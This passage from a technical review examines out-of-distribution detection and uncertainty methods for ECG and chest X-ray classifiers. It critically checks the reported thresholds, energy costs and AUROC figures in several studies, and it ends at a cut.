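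Developers check thresholds and uncertainty estimates on a particular set of test data, and neither is reliable if later recordings come from a different population or device. Elul and colleagues therefore wanted a further safeguard that would let the system flag both its answer and its stated uncertainty as irrelevant in such cases.

A later benchmark supports their concern. Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*, compared 11 uncertainty methods on Holter recordings. With four runs of Monte Carlo dropout, specificity was 97.8% on new patients from the training dataset but 60.2% on an outside dataset. The calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 9.5 to 14.9 percentage points. The same network without dropout runs had a specificity of 75.2% on the outside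 data, so the runs did not reduce false alarms there.

### A classifier that identifies the dataset

The extra safeguard, which Elul and colleagues call a relevance indicator, is a single-layer classifier that estimates which of three training datasets a segment came from: the Normal Sinus Rhythm, Long-Term Atrial Fibrillation or MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database, all from PhysioNet. The indicator's score is the highest of the three probabilities. If the score is low, the segment does not clearly belong to any of the datasets, and the system flags it as unsuitable for analysis.

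The dataset classifier learns from the shared features without altering them. Normally, a head's errors produce a gradient, a correction signal that travels back through the network and adjusts the features to suit that head. Elul and colleagues multiply this gradient by −γ before it reaches the shared network. For another head, which is trained to identify the patient, γ is 0.1. The minus sign makes the features less useful for recognising individuals, which should help the system with new patients. For the dataset classifier, γ is zero, so its errors change only the classifier itself.

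Elul and colleagues could have used the minus sign here too, to remove the traces of each dataset from the features. They expected this to improve performance on new datasets, but it would also have removed most of the information the indicator relies on. They judged that a warning was more valuable to clinicians than better generalisation. Khattak and colleagues later found that traces of the recording equipment ruined their ECG encoders' predictions in Brazil and Shanghai, which shows how serious this choice is.

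The indicator shares a weakness with softmax diagnosis. If the three probabilities add up to 100%, as is usual, a segment that resembles one dataset much more than the other two gets a high score, even if it is very unlike all three. The system might also refuse a familiar segment that could have come from either of two datasets, because probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% would give it a low score.

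### Refusing 95% of unfamiliar segments

Elul and colleagues trained the system on half the patients in the three datasets. They tested it on the other half and on two datasets not used in training, the MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation Database and the Telemetric and Holter ECG Warehouse. Rahman and colleagues also used the MIT-BIH database as their outside data. The datasets differ in recording equipment and population, and the team kept noisy segments in. An extended test added single-lead recordings from two more sources, for a total of 6,584 patients.

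The team used a random 20% of the test data to choose thresholds and the rest to measure performance. At the 0.05 setting, the indicator may accept at most 5% of segments from unfamiliar datasets. It rejected 95% of them, matching the target the team had chosen, but kept only 40% of the segments from familiar datasets. With OOD inputs as the positive class, this is an FPR95 of 60%.

Choosing the threshold required segments from the unfamiliar datasets. A hospital has no such segments from a device it has not encountered, so the 95% for these two datasets may not hold for a third.

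In a simulated screening programme, Elul and colleagues allowed each head one false positive per 10,000 negative segments. When they ignored the indicator, overall performance fell noticeably and the system exceeded its false-positive limits. With the indicator and strict thresholds, nine of the ten heads stayed within the limit.

The exception was the head for normal-looking segments from patients with an arrhythmia, which had a false-positive rate of 41%. Elul and colleagues explain that the head sometimes confuses these segments with those of healthy people, since cardiologists cannot tell them apart either. This does not explain why the same head had no false positives elsewhere in the paper, under a looser limit of 1%. A stricter threshold cannot produce more false positives on the same segments, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

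The price of the strict settings varied greatly between rhythms:

| Rhythm | Segments | Analysed with strict settings | Detected with strict settings | Detected with conventional thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 545,430 | 59% | 28% | 66% |
| Ventricular bigeminy | 19,044 | 28% | 27% | 90% |
| Sinus bradycardia | 46,832 | 19% | 18% | 86% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 16,024 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 66% |
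| Ventricular tachycardia | 5,787 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 80% |

*Percentages of all segments with each rhythm, calculated from the counts and sensitivities of Elul and colleagues.*

Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart that can be fatal. The paper reports a sensitivity of 88% for it under the strict settings, but only for the 146 segments that the system analysed. Of all 5,787 segments, the system detected about 128. Some of the refused segments came from the unfamiliar datasets, which the system was meant to refuse, so the table does not show how many familiar segments of each rhythm were refused.

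### Losing 60% of familiar segments in a clinic

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 segments, 100 of them from an unfamiliar source. At the published rates, the indicator would accept 360 familiar segments and 5 unfamiliar ones. It would flag the remaining 635, of which only 95, or 15%, would be unfamiliar. Unfamiliar segments would make up 1.4% of the automatic answers instead of 10%, but the system would answer only 36.5% of all segments, and the clinic would need someone to read the rest.

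The consequences of a refusal depend on the length of the recording. Each segment starts four beats after the last, so consecutive segments overlap almost completely, and a day-long recording of 100,000 beats yields about 25,000 of them. If the refusals are scattered through the day, the remaining segments will still show a rhythm that lasts for hours, but a burst of ventricular tachycardia may fall entirely within refused segments. In a one-minute screening test, a single refusal could leave the patient without a result.

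Someone must also decide what to do after a refusal. Repeating the recording may help if an electrode was loose, but not if the indicator is reacting to the device. Sending every refusal to a cardiologist is safe but would remove much of the benefit of automatic screening. Dropping refused recordings without telling anyone would be the most dangerous choice, because patients who hear nothing could assume their result was normal.

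A retrospective simulation cannot settle these questions. No clinician read the refused segments, and nobody measured how long reading them would take or whether patients would have been better off. The datasets are also research collections, and their mix of rhythms is unlike that of people who attend screening.

Elul and colleagues say they chose the thresholds on one group of patients and tested them on another. However, the data used to choose the thresholds contain 20% to 22% of the segments for every rhythm except the rarest, which has only 66 segments. Such even shares would be unlikely if the team had assigned whole patients to one set or the other. If they assigned individual segments instead, they tested the thresholds on near-copies of the data used to choose them, because the segments overlap. That would make the false-positive limits look more reliable than they are.

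Traces of the dataset may also have helped with the diagnoses. The healthy people in the training data probably came mostly from the Normal Sinus Rhythm Database, and the patients from the other two. A head could then separate healthy people from patients by recognising the dataset, since the indicator works only if the features contain this information. This could partly explain why the system labelled as healthy only three of 360,478 normal-looking segments from patients with arrhythmias. Elul and colleagues do not present their system as ready for deployment.

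### Uncertainty in recordings made at home

Many ECGs now come from patients' homes. *From clinic to couch* (Zillekens, 2026), presented at a cardiology congress, tested whether Monte Carlo dropout reacts to that change. The team trained models on different mixtures of resting ECGs from clinics, Holter recordings and telemedical ECGs, which patients record themselves with a few non-standard leads. Models trained mainly on one type of recording often did worse on another, and their uncertainty consistently rose when the recording type changed.

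This is encouraging for using uncertainty to flag a new type of recording. But an average increase across a group does not show that uncertainty can identify the individual recordings a model gets wrong. Rahman and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since a model can be less certain on outside data and still much too confident.

In the same study, the team also reduced errors without refusing any recordings, by shifting the balance of the training data towards telemedical ECGs. Accuracy on 1,000 telemedical ECGs rose from 91.7% to 94.8%, reducing the number of errors from 83 to 52.

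### Adapting the model instead

ADAPTOOD, which Vavaroutas and colleagues published in June 2026, uses this approach with far fewer new recordings. It starts with a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation in single-lead ECGs and retrains part of it on a small labelled dataset from the new source. The amount of retraining depends on how different the new data are.

To measure this, ADAPTOOD reduces each ECG to its position along the single direction in which the data vary most. It then compares the old and new data using the Mahalanobis distance and the Hellinger distance, which is larger when two probability distributions overlap less. After scaling, the average of the two gives a severity D. For a network with L layers, the number of layers to retrain is:

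L × [(1 − D) + exp(−αD)] / 2

The constant α controls how quickly the second term falls. With ten layers and α = 1, the formula gives about eight layers to retrain for a mild shift (D = 0.2) and about three for a severe one (D = 0.8). Larger shifts therefore lead to less retraining, the opposite of what the paper describes.

ADAPTOOD was nevertheless the most accurate method on all five test datasets, beating the best alternative by 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points. It isn't clear that the severity measure caused this improvement. The team also tuned the training settings and used a compact way of updating the weights, and no experiment kept these changes while fixing the number of retrained layers. On the one 12-lead dataset, accuracy was 92.2% but sensitivity was only 64.1%, so an adapted model can still miss many patients.

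The method needs labeled recordings from each new source (100 to 1,000 in these experiments). A hospital can feasibly label that many when it buys a new device, but the method can't be used for a single odd recording.

Adapting a model without labels is possible but can do harm. *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (Kim, 2026) adapts a heartbeat classifier, which compares beats with stored prototypes, to each patient using the first five minutes of the recording. The method measures how the patient's normal beats differ from the normal prototype, then shifts that prototype and the one for supraventricular beats (early beats from above the lower chambers) to match. It leaves the ventricular prototype in place because ventricular beats spread through the heart by a different route, so normal beats are a poor guide to their shape.

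Kim tested the method on chest-patch recordings from 493 patients and measured F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. The average F1 for supraventricular and ventricular beats rose from 34.5% to 48.7%, and false ventricular alarms fell from 41.1 to 13.2 per hour. Three general-purpose adaptation methods scored 24.7% to 28.3%, below the unadapted model. Kim thinks this is probably because these methods rely on a balanced mix of beats, while 98.6% of the beats used for adaptation were normal. The successful method still lowered the score of 87 of the 451 patients for whom Kim could compare the adapted and original models.

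*Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification via SQI-Gated Self-Training and Beat-Rhythm Consistency* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this risk by letting the model learn from its own answers only when the signal is clean and the model is confident. For a model trained in Germany, the method raised the average F1 on Chinese and American ECGs from 60.6% to 62.4%, whereas one of the general-purpose methods that Kim tested lowered it to 49.5%. However, the restriction applies only to learning, so the model still diagnoses noisy recordings.

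Refusal and adaptation suit different problems. Adapting the model once is clearly better for a new device whose recordings are all unfamiliar, such as the handheld recorder in Coppola and colleagues' study. If a patient has a disease that the model never learned, adaptation without labels cannot add the missing diagnosis and may even push the recording toward a wrong one. Refusing the recording at least sends it to a clinician. A failed adaptation is also harder to notice, because the model still answers every case.

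A hospital could combine the two by adapting the model to each new device and refusing only the recordings that remain unusual for that device. Clinicians' labels for the refused recordings could then be used as training data for the next adaptation. None of these studies tested such a system. It would need a new indicator threshold after every adaptation, since retraining changes the features the indicator depends on.

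## Unseen heart diseases and noisy signals on wearable ECG monitors

Elul and colleagues' system has to run its diagnostic network before it can reject a recording, and Monte Carlo dropout has to run the network many times. This computation strains the small battery of an adhesive patch that monitors a patient for days. In November 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues compared such methods with one that needs less computation, in which a small filter network screens each ten-second window of ECG before the classifier runs.

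The filter is meant to catch both noise and diseases absent from training. It was very good at catching noise but mediocre with the unseen diseases.

### Mapping familiar recordings to one point

The filter they examined most closely is Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced and tested on images. A network φ converts each recording x into a list of numbers, and its only training task is to place admissible recordings close to a fixed point c, the centre. Admissible recordings are healthy ECGs and those showing diseases the classifier has learned. For n training recordings, the loss is:

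loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

The OOD score of a new recording is its own squared distance from the centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

If the network outputs two numbers and the centre is (2, 1), a recording mapped to (2.1, 0.9) scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and one mapped to (3, 1.5) scores 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the shape of an existing embedding, whereas Deep SVDD trains the embedding so that recordings can be scored by their ordinary Euclidean distance from the centre.

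A network that gives the same output for every input can reduce the distance in the loss to zero, but it detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues proved that this is an optimal solution if training can also move the centre, because a network with all its weights at zero maps everything to one point. The same can happen if the layers add learned constants (bias terms). Ruff and colleagues therefore advise against bias terms and fix the centre before training, at the average output of the untrained network on some of the data. Ibrahim and colleagues also keep the centre fixed.

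Without the shortcut, the network has to find features that the training recordings share and ignore those that vary between them. A recording that lacks the shared features should land far from the centre. But the network is trained only on familiar recordings, so a recording of a new disease that affects only the ignored features can also land close to the centre.

### Withholding one disease group at a time

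Ibrahim and colleagues withheld four disease groups from PTB-XL. For each group, they removed every training ECG with that label, even if the patient also had a condition that remained in training. The noise test used a separate dataset from Brno University of Technology, with 18 long, single-lead recordings made during daily activities.

Among the competing filters, an autoencoder compresses a recording and rebuilds it, and the score is the reconstruction error. A masked transformer replaces each time step in turn with a random value and measures how well it can restore the original. A normalizing flow estimates the probability density of the recording. The Monte Carlo dropout score measures disagreement between runs. It is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the individual runs, summed over the labels. The invented segments A and B in the previous section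 had identical entropy, but they would score about 0.0005 and 0.11 respectively.

| Withheld from training | Deep SVDD | Best other filter | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 0.779 | 0.811 (normalizing flow) | 0.694 |
| Conduction disturbance | 0.766 | 0.757 (masked transformer) | 0.683 |
| ST/T changes | 0.665 | 0.666 (normalizing flow) | 0.740 |
| Heart attack | 0.673 | 0.697 (masked transformer) | 0.706 |
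| Severe noise | 0.990 | 0.990 (autoencoder) | not tested |

*AUROC from Ibrahim and colleagues. Each value is the best average over five training runs among the configurations tested.*

No method did best on every disease, and none of the disease results is strong. Filters did better on hypertrophy and conduction disturbance, while Monte Carlo dropout did better on ST/T changes and heart attacks.

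Small differences between the filters probably mean little, because the same team had found two of them in the opposite order a year earlier, using the same dataset and general design. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.692 for Deep SVDD on withheld heart attacks and 0.665 for the masked transformer.

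### Why noise is easier to catch than a new disease

In the Brno data, experts marked a signal as unfit for analysis when they could not detect the QRS complexes. Noise this severe destroys the most prominent feature of an ECG, and every filter in the 2026 study reached about 0.97 or higher. A new disease usually leaves the P wave, QRS complex and T wave in place and changes their size, shape or timing, which also vary between healthy people.

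Heart diseases also resemble each other on an ECG. Thickened heart muscle and conduction faults often alter the T wave and the ST segment, the stretch of the trace just before it. When Ibrahim and colleagues withheld ECGs with ST/T changes or heart attacks from training, the remaining data still contained similar shapes from patients with other conditions, so the filters learned to accept them. In their 2025 paper, Ibrahim and colleagues thought this was the main reason for the low scores on these two groups. According to the later study, this explanation is still plausible, but nobody has checked which overlapping features remain in the training data.

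Overlap with other diseases does not make a disease hard for every method to detect, since Monte Carlo dropout had its best result on ST/T changes. Overlap may even help this method. If a trace partly resembles both hypertrophy and a conduction fault, repeated dropout runs could produce different labels, whereas a filter that detects only unusual shapes would not flag the trace.

An autoencoder filter can learn to rebuild waveforms so well that it also rebuilds those of a disease absent from its training data, which would explain its AUROC of only 0.590 on heart attacks. The 2025 study also included a diffusion model, which adds noise to a recording and is then meant to restore a normal version. It scored 0.518 on heart attacks, close to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the added noise left the slow components of the ECG largely intact, so the abnormalities remained.

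The noise and disease results are not directly comparable because the two tests used different datasets, numbers of leads and preprocessing. The team also reduced each PTB-XL window from 5,000 measurements per lead to 512. This removes frequencies above about 26 Hz, which could hide subtle signs of disease while leaving large disruptions to the signal visible.

### Counting rejections as correct decisions

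A modest detector can still be useful if it removes enough of the recordings a classifier would misclassify. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues combined the Deep SVDD filter with a classifier and added electrode-motion noise to about 16.5% of the PTB-XL test recordings. They counted a recording as invalid if it contained noise, the withheld disease or both.

The system's decision counted as correct if it rejected an invalid recording, or if it accepted a valid one and got all four remaining diagnostic labels right. As the rejection rate rises from zero, the share of correct decisions increases, then falls once the filter starts to reject too many recordings that the classifier could have labeled correctly. The table shows each method at its peak.

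| Withheld group | Filter and classifier: correct / rejected | Energy per window | Monte Carlo dropout: correct / rejected | Energy per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 65.0% / 22.0% | 6.99 mJ | 60.1% / 28.5% | 52.53 mJ |
| Conduction disturbance | 65.1% / 28.0% | 6.76 mJ | 60.9% / 35.0% | 52.53 mJ |
| ST/T changes | 61.6% / 29.5% | 5.43 mJ | 62.8% / 42.5% | 52.53 mJ |
| Heart attack | 62.6% / 35.0% | 1.93 mJ | 62.5% / 47.5% | 52.53 mJ |

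*Results from Ibrahim and colleagues for their smallest classifier on an ordinary processor. Energy is in millijoules (mJ).*

The filter raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points over the same classifier without rejection. This is a large improvement, but more than a third of the decisions were still wrong. Many of the correct decisions were rejections rather than diagnoses. Rejecting a noisy recording or an unseen disease counts as correct, so a system that rejected everything would get credit for all of those cases without diagnosing anyone. In the heart attack experiment, 62.6% of decisions were correct, and rejections could account for up to 35 of those percentage points.

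Ibrahim and colleagues set each method's rejection threshold to the value that gave the most correct decisions on the test data. They also used test results to choose the network configurations. They acknowledge that this makes the figures optimistic, since a device in use has no labels for finding its best threshold. All the methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute figures.

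With roughly 2,200 test recordings, choosing the threshold this way probably inflates the results only slightly. A bigger problem is that the best threshold depends on how common invalid recordings are. Suppose a filter rejects 60% of invalid recordings and 15% of valid ones, and the classifier is right about 70% of the valid recordings it receives:

| Share of recordings that are invalid | Correct without the filter | Correct with the filter |
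|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42.0% | 59.7% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 59.5% |

The same filter adds almost 18 percentage points in the first case and subtracts 7 in the second. By this measure, it does more harm than good when fewer than about 15% of recordings are invalid. The numbers are invented, but a hospital that copied a threshold from the PTB-XL experiments could make this mistake, because noise alone affected 16.5% of those recordings. Missing a dangerous disease may be much worse than rejecting a readable window, but the measure weights the two errors equally.

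The test recordings also came from 12-lead hospital ECGs of resting patients. To simulate a wearable device, the team added recorded noise, reusing its two channels across all 12 leads. Most wearable patches have only one or two leads, so a filter on a patch would have less information about an unseen disease.

### What the filter costs in energy

Every window goes through the filter, but only accepted windows go through the classifier. If the filter uses energy E(f), one run of the classifier uses E(c), and the filter rejects a share r of the windows, the average energy per window is:

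E = E(f) + (1 − r) × E(c)

Monte Carlo dropout with K runs uses K × E(c) of energy, where E(c) is the energy of one classifier run. Rejecting more windows doesn't reduce this, because all K runs must finish before the method can reject a window. The smallest classifier uses about 1.75 mJ per run, so 30 runs use 52.53 mJ. In the hypertrophy experiment, the filter uses about 5.62 mJ, and the total with the classifier is 5.62 + 0.78 × 1.75 = 6.99 mJ.

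The filter in this case uses about three times as much energy as the classifier it protects. Running the classifier once without any safeguard would have used less energy in all four experiments. The filter saves energy only compared with methods that run the classifier repeatedly, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that they did not test uncertainty methods that need only one run.

The filter saves more energy when the classifier is larger. A classifier four times as wide uses about 18 mJ per run, but adding the heart attack filter lowers the average to about 12.6 mJ because so many windows never reach the classifier. Monte Carlo dropout with this classifier took 41 to 61 seconds to analyse each ten-second window, so it could not run in real time.

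Ibrahim and colleagues cite a wireless ECG patch that runs on 1 milliwatt in total, or 10 mJ every ten seconds. Monte Carlo dropout with the small classifier would use more than five times that on an ordinary processor. On a chip with a neural network accelerator, it uses 3.85 mJ, and its average AUROC on the four diseases is 0.703, against 0.700 for Deep SVDD. The filter and classifier together use less energy there, under 1 mJ, but Monte Carlo dropout becomes a realistic option. The energy figures for these models cover only the neural networks, not the sensor, the radio or the rest of the device.

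A patch that analyses one window every ten seconds processes 8,640 windows a day. At the rejection rates in the table, the filter would reject about 1,900 to 3,000 of these per patient. Sending them all by radio could drain the battery, and no clinician could read them all.

The device also needs to identify why it rejected a window, because a patient can fix a loose electrode but needs a doctor for an unseen disease. A single OOD score does not distinguish the two. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) suggest adding a motion sensor to help separate movement from heart problems. Another option is to check for noise first with a separate filter, so that the threshold for unseen diseases could be set without regard to noise. This would use very little energy, since the best autoencoder for noise used less than 0.1 mJ per window.

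### Scoring the classifier's outputs

Yu and colleagues look for unseen arrhythmias in the outputs of the classifier itself, which takes only one run. They use the energy score, a term borrowed from physics that has nothing to do with battery use. For the diagnostic scores z(1) to z(K), it is:

E(x) = −log [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Energy also depends on the overall level of the scores, so the two invented recordings have different energies despite their identical softmax probabilities. The recording with scores of 4, 1 and 0 has an energy of −4.07, and the one with scores of −6, −9 and −10 has an energy of 5.93.

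*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed using energy to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers, and showed that ordinary training tends to lower the energy of the training data. The logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the highest diagnostic score. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high value for this score, so adding the two cancels some of the information that could separate them from unfamiliar inputs.

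On a classifier of small photographs, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, with familiar images as the positive class. The average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, and AUROC fell on two of the six OOD collections.

Yu and colleagues combine it with ReAct, a method that limits the values in the layer just before the diagnostic scores. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, had noticed that unfamiliar photographs often produce a few extremely high values in this layer, which make the classifier overconfident. ReAct replaces every value h above a cap c with the cap itself:

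h′ = min(h, c)

Suppose a diagnostic score is the sum of two values plus half of a third. A familiar recording with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 scores 2.2, and an unfamiliar one with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 6.0 scores 4.3. Capping each value at 1 leaves the familiar recording's score at 2.2 but lowers the unfamiliar one's to 1.8.

In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, adding the cap to the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%, again with familiar images as positive. The classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 75.1% to 73.8%. The system can avoid this loss by using the capped values to detect unfamiliar inputs and the original values to classify the rest.

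### An activation cap tuned on the test set

Yu and colleagues tested the combination on single heartbeats from two public databases. They left certain types of beat out of training and measured how well the energy score separated these from the types included in training.

| Withheld beats | Unseen / familiar beats in the test | Softmax | Energy score alone | Energy score with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
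| MIT-BIH: early atrial beats, right bundle branch block | 1,331 / 21,222 | 70.39% | 95.98% | 97.27% |
| MIT-BIH: left bundle branch block, early ventricular beats | 2,457 / 20,096 | 71.84% | 54.30% | 84.94% |
| INCART: early atrial beats | 290 / 47,580 | 14.29% | 64.36% | 69.63% |

*AUROC from Yu and colleagues. In bundle branch block, the electrical signal is delayed on one side of the heart.*

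They tried capping the layer's values at different percentiles of those produced by familiar beats, and kept the percentile that worked best on a test set of familiar and unseen beats. They chose the threshold for flagging by minimising the detection error, which also requires examples of unseen beats. A clinic would have no such examples, which is also a problem for the threshold of Elul and colleagues. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their cap with images of pure random noise, and Liu and colleagues set the threshold with familiar data alone.

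The tuned cap does not explain the good result on the first task, where the energy score alone reached almost 96%. On the second task, the cap's apparent gain of 30 percentage points depends on a reported AUROC of 54.30% without it, which cannot be right. Yu and colleagues report a detection error of 21.16% for the same test, so the two error rates add up to about 42% at some threshold, which implies an AUROC of at least 57.7%. The detection error and the precision-recall area are also almost the same with and without the cap, so its real effect was probably small.

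### One patient's heartbeats

The first MIT-BIH result looks less impressive because one patient, a 72-year-old woman, contributed 94% of the unseen beats. According to PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory*, all 1,254 beats with right bundle branch block in the test set come from her recording, record 231. The detector may therefore have responded to something peculiar to that recording instead of the disease. The record also contains 314 normal beats, and if the detector flagged those too, it was reacting to the patient.

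The remaining 77 unseen beats are early atrial beats, too few to affect the result much. A detector that separated the woman's 1,254 beats perfectly and guessed at random on these 77 would have an AUROC of 97.1%, almost exactly the published figure.

For the second task, Yu and colleagues withheld left bundle branch block from training, but the test set contains no beats of this type. The 84.94% result therefore applies only to early ventricular beats, about 89% of which came from three patients.

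### Why 99.75% means little on INCART

In the INCART test, which covers only early atrial beats, the AUROC falls to 69.63%. These beats are hard to recognise by shape because they often spread through the lower chambers along the normal route, so the QRS complex looks normal. Their early timing is an important clue, but Yu and colleagues report cutting the ECG into 260-millisecond windows, about a quarter of a typical beat at rest, which are too short to show when the previous beat occurred.

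They nevertheless report an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.75%. With familiar beats as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted beats that are familiar, and recall is the share of familiar beats that the detector accepts. The area summarises precision over all levels of recall. Because 47,580 of the 47,870 test beats are familiar, a detector that guesses at random would have a precision of about 99.4% at every level of recall, and so the same area.

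The competing methods' results show the problem clearly. ODIN, an older method based on adjusted softmax probabilities, had a precision-recall area of 99.39% even though its AUROC was 43.68%, worse than guessing. Ordinary softmax confidence had an area of 90.59% with an AUROC of only 14.29%. If unseen beats were the positive class, random guessing would give an area of about 0.6%, so any real success at finding them would be easy to see.

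The softmax score's AUROC of 14.29% means that the classifier was usually more confident about the unseen beats than about the familiar ones. Reversing the score would have given 85.71%, much better than the energy score with the cap. But nobody could have known to reverse it without first seeing examples of the unseen beats. Choosing the cap involves the same difficulty.

FPR95 on INCART was 100%, so the detector would be useless at that threshold whichever class was treated as positive. Yu and colleagues define unseen beats as positive, which means the detector would have to flag every familiar beat to catch 95% of the unseen ones. The precision-recall figures suggest they may have treated familiar beats as positive instead. In that case, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar beats would also accept all 290 unseen ones.

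The energy score is still worth testing on wearables because it needs only one run of the classifier, which uses about 1.75 mJ for the smallest classifier in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. The score would have to be adapted to that classifier, which gives each label a separate probability instead of using softmax. Testing it on the same withheld disease groups, with the cap and threshold chosen using only familiar recordings, would show whether a separate filter is worth the extra energy it uses.

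## Chest X-rays with pacemakers and the choice of network layer

The energy score uses a classifier's diagnostic scores, which may contain little information about an unfamiliar object. A pacemaker, for example, is obvious on a chest X-ray but helps little in recognising fluid around the lungs, so a network trained for that task may discard most of the information about it. Studies that use the Mahalanobis distance still commonly measure it at the last hidden layer, just before the diagnostic scores. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured it throughout the network and found that the last hidden layer was often a poor choice.

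### An embedding after every operation

The study used ResNet18 and VGG16, two standard image classifiers. Each is a chain of modules, simple operations such as applying filters, rescaling the results or replacing negative values with zero (a ReLU module). Most modules produce a stack of feature maps, grids that record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Anthony and Kamnitsas averaged each map over its positions, so a module with 512 maps gave an embedding of 512 numbers. After every module, they scored each new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a single trained network gave dozens of OOD scores per image.

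Early layers represent edges and simple textures, and later layers represent more complex combinations of them, according to *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The deepest layers are also highly specialised for the training task, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*.

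Averaging a map over its positions dilutes the signal from small objects. Suppose a map has 49 positions with a value of 0.2 everywhere, and a foreign object raises two of them to 5. The average rises from 0.2 to about 0.4. That is a shift of about ten standard deviations if the average normally varies by 0.02 between training images, but only about one if it varies by 0.2. A layer is therefore useful for detecting an object if it responds to the object and varies little without it.

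### Squares, rings and pacemakers

The X-rays came from CheXpert, a large public collection. Anthony and Kamnitsas first trained ResNet18 to distinguish an enlarged heart from a pneumothorax (air around the lung), then added artificial objects to the test images. Grey squares covering 5% to 10% of the image were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, and AUROC was poor at the last hidden layer. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Layer weights tuned for one shape made the other harder to detect.

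To test OOD detection on real objects, the team labelled half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays by hand, because the dataset's label for support devices did not separate pacemakers from catheters and other equipment. They trained networks to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on X-rays without devices, and used X-rays with pacemakers as OOD data. In another experiment, they trained on X-rays of men and used X-rays of women as OOD data.

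| OOD score | Pacemakers: ResNet18 / VGG16 | Unseen sex: ResNet18 / VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.584 / 0.583 | 0.570 / 0.566 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 / 0.558 | 0.556 / 0.552 |
| Mahalanobis, equal-weight sum of layers | 0.645 / 0.660 | 0.643 / 0.630 |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 / 0.674 | 0.703 / 0.667 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 / 0.764 | 0.722 / 0.763 |

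*AUROC from Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), averaged over five splits of the data.*

At the last hidden layer, the distance was barely better than chance and slightly worse than softmax confidence. The same formula reached about 0.75 for pacemakers at a better layer of the same network. Finding that layer required OOD examples, so the last row is an upper limit rather than a result a hospital could expect.

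In ResNet18, the best layer for detecting pacemakers came after module 51, in the last of the network's four main stages, while the best layer for unseen sex came after module 44, in the third. Detecting pacemakers may require deeper layers because they have a more complex shape than a grey square. But people with pacemakers also tend to have diseased hearts, so the detector may have responded partly to the patients' anatomy. Repeating the test with the pacemakers edited out would have separated the two explanations, but the study did not do this. It also did not report whether pacemakers made the diagnosis of pleural effusion less accurate.

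### Several detectors on a common scale

Since nobody knows which objects will appear in a clinic, Anthony and Kamnitsas proposed a separate detector for each of the four stages. Each detector adds up the distances from the layers in its stage, but the distances must first be on a common scale.

Without this step, layers with more values in their embeddings tend to dominate. The squared Mahalanobis distance from training images to their own class centre averages M, the number of values in the embedding. If the data are Gaussian, the standard deviation of this squared distance is √(2M). Typical squared distances are then 64 ± 11 for a layer with 64 values and 512 ± 32 for a layer with 512.

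Suppose an image has a distance of 98 in the smaller layer, three standard deviations above average, and 480 in the larger one, one standard deviation below. The sum is 578, almost exactly the usual 576, so the warning from the smaller layer disappears. The remedy is to subtract each layer's average and divide by its standard deviation before adding:

score = Σ [D(l) − mean of D(l)] / standard deviation of D(l)

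Here D(l) is the distance at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers in one stage. The image now scores 3 − 1 = 2, compared with an average of 0. The means and standard deviations come from the training images, so this step needs no OOD examples.

For pacemakers, the four ResNet18 detectors had AUROCs of 0.636, 0.688, 0.717 and 0.762 when they used only ReLU modules. These modules generally gave better results than the modules just before them. The best detector was slightly better than the best single layer, but the main benefit is that developers have to choose among four options instead of dozens.

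The team also tested all four detectors together, flagging an image if any of them exceeded its threshold. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of OOD images flagged and the share of familiar images accepted. Across the pacemaker and unseen-sex tasks, the combined detectors reached 71.4%, compared with 67.6% for an equal-weight sum of layers and 68.1% for a sum with tuned weights. The team searched for the thresholds that worked best on these two tasks, and they describe the result as a theoretical upper bound.

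Even at this upper bound, a system with equal error rates would miss 29% of the OOD images and flag 29% of the familiar ones. Using several detectors also raises the false alarm rate. Four detectors that each flag 5% of familiar images could together flag up to 20%. A hospital could keep the total at or below 5% by setting each detector to flag no more than 1.25%. It would need only familiar images to set these thresholds, but the stricter thresholds would miss more foreign objects.

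### Artefacts that leave a model confident

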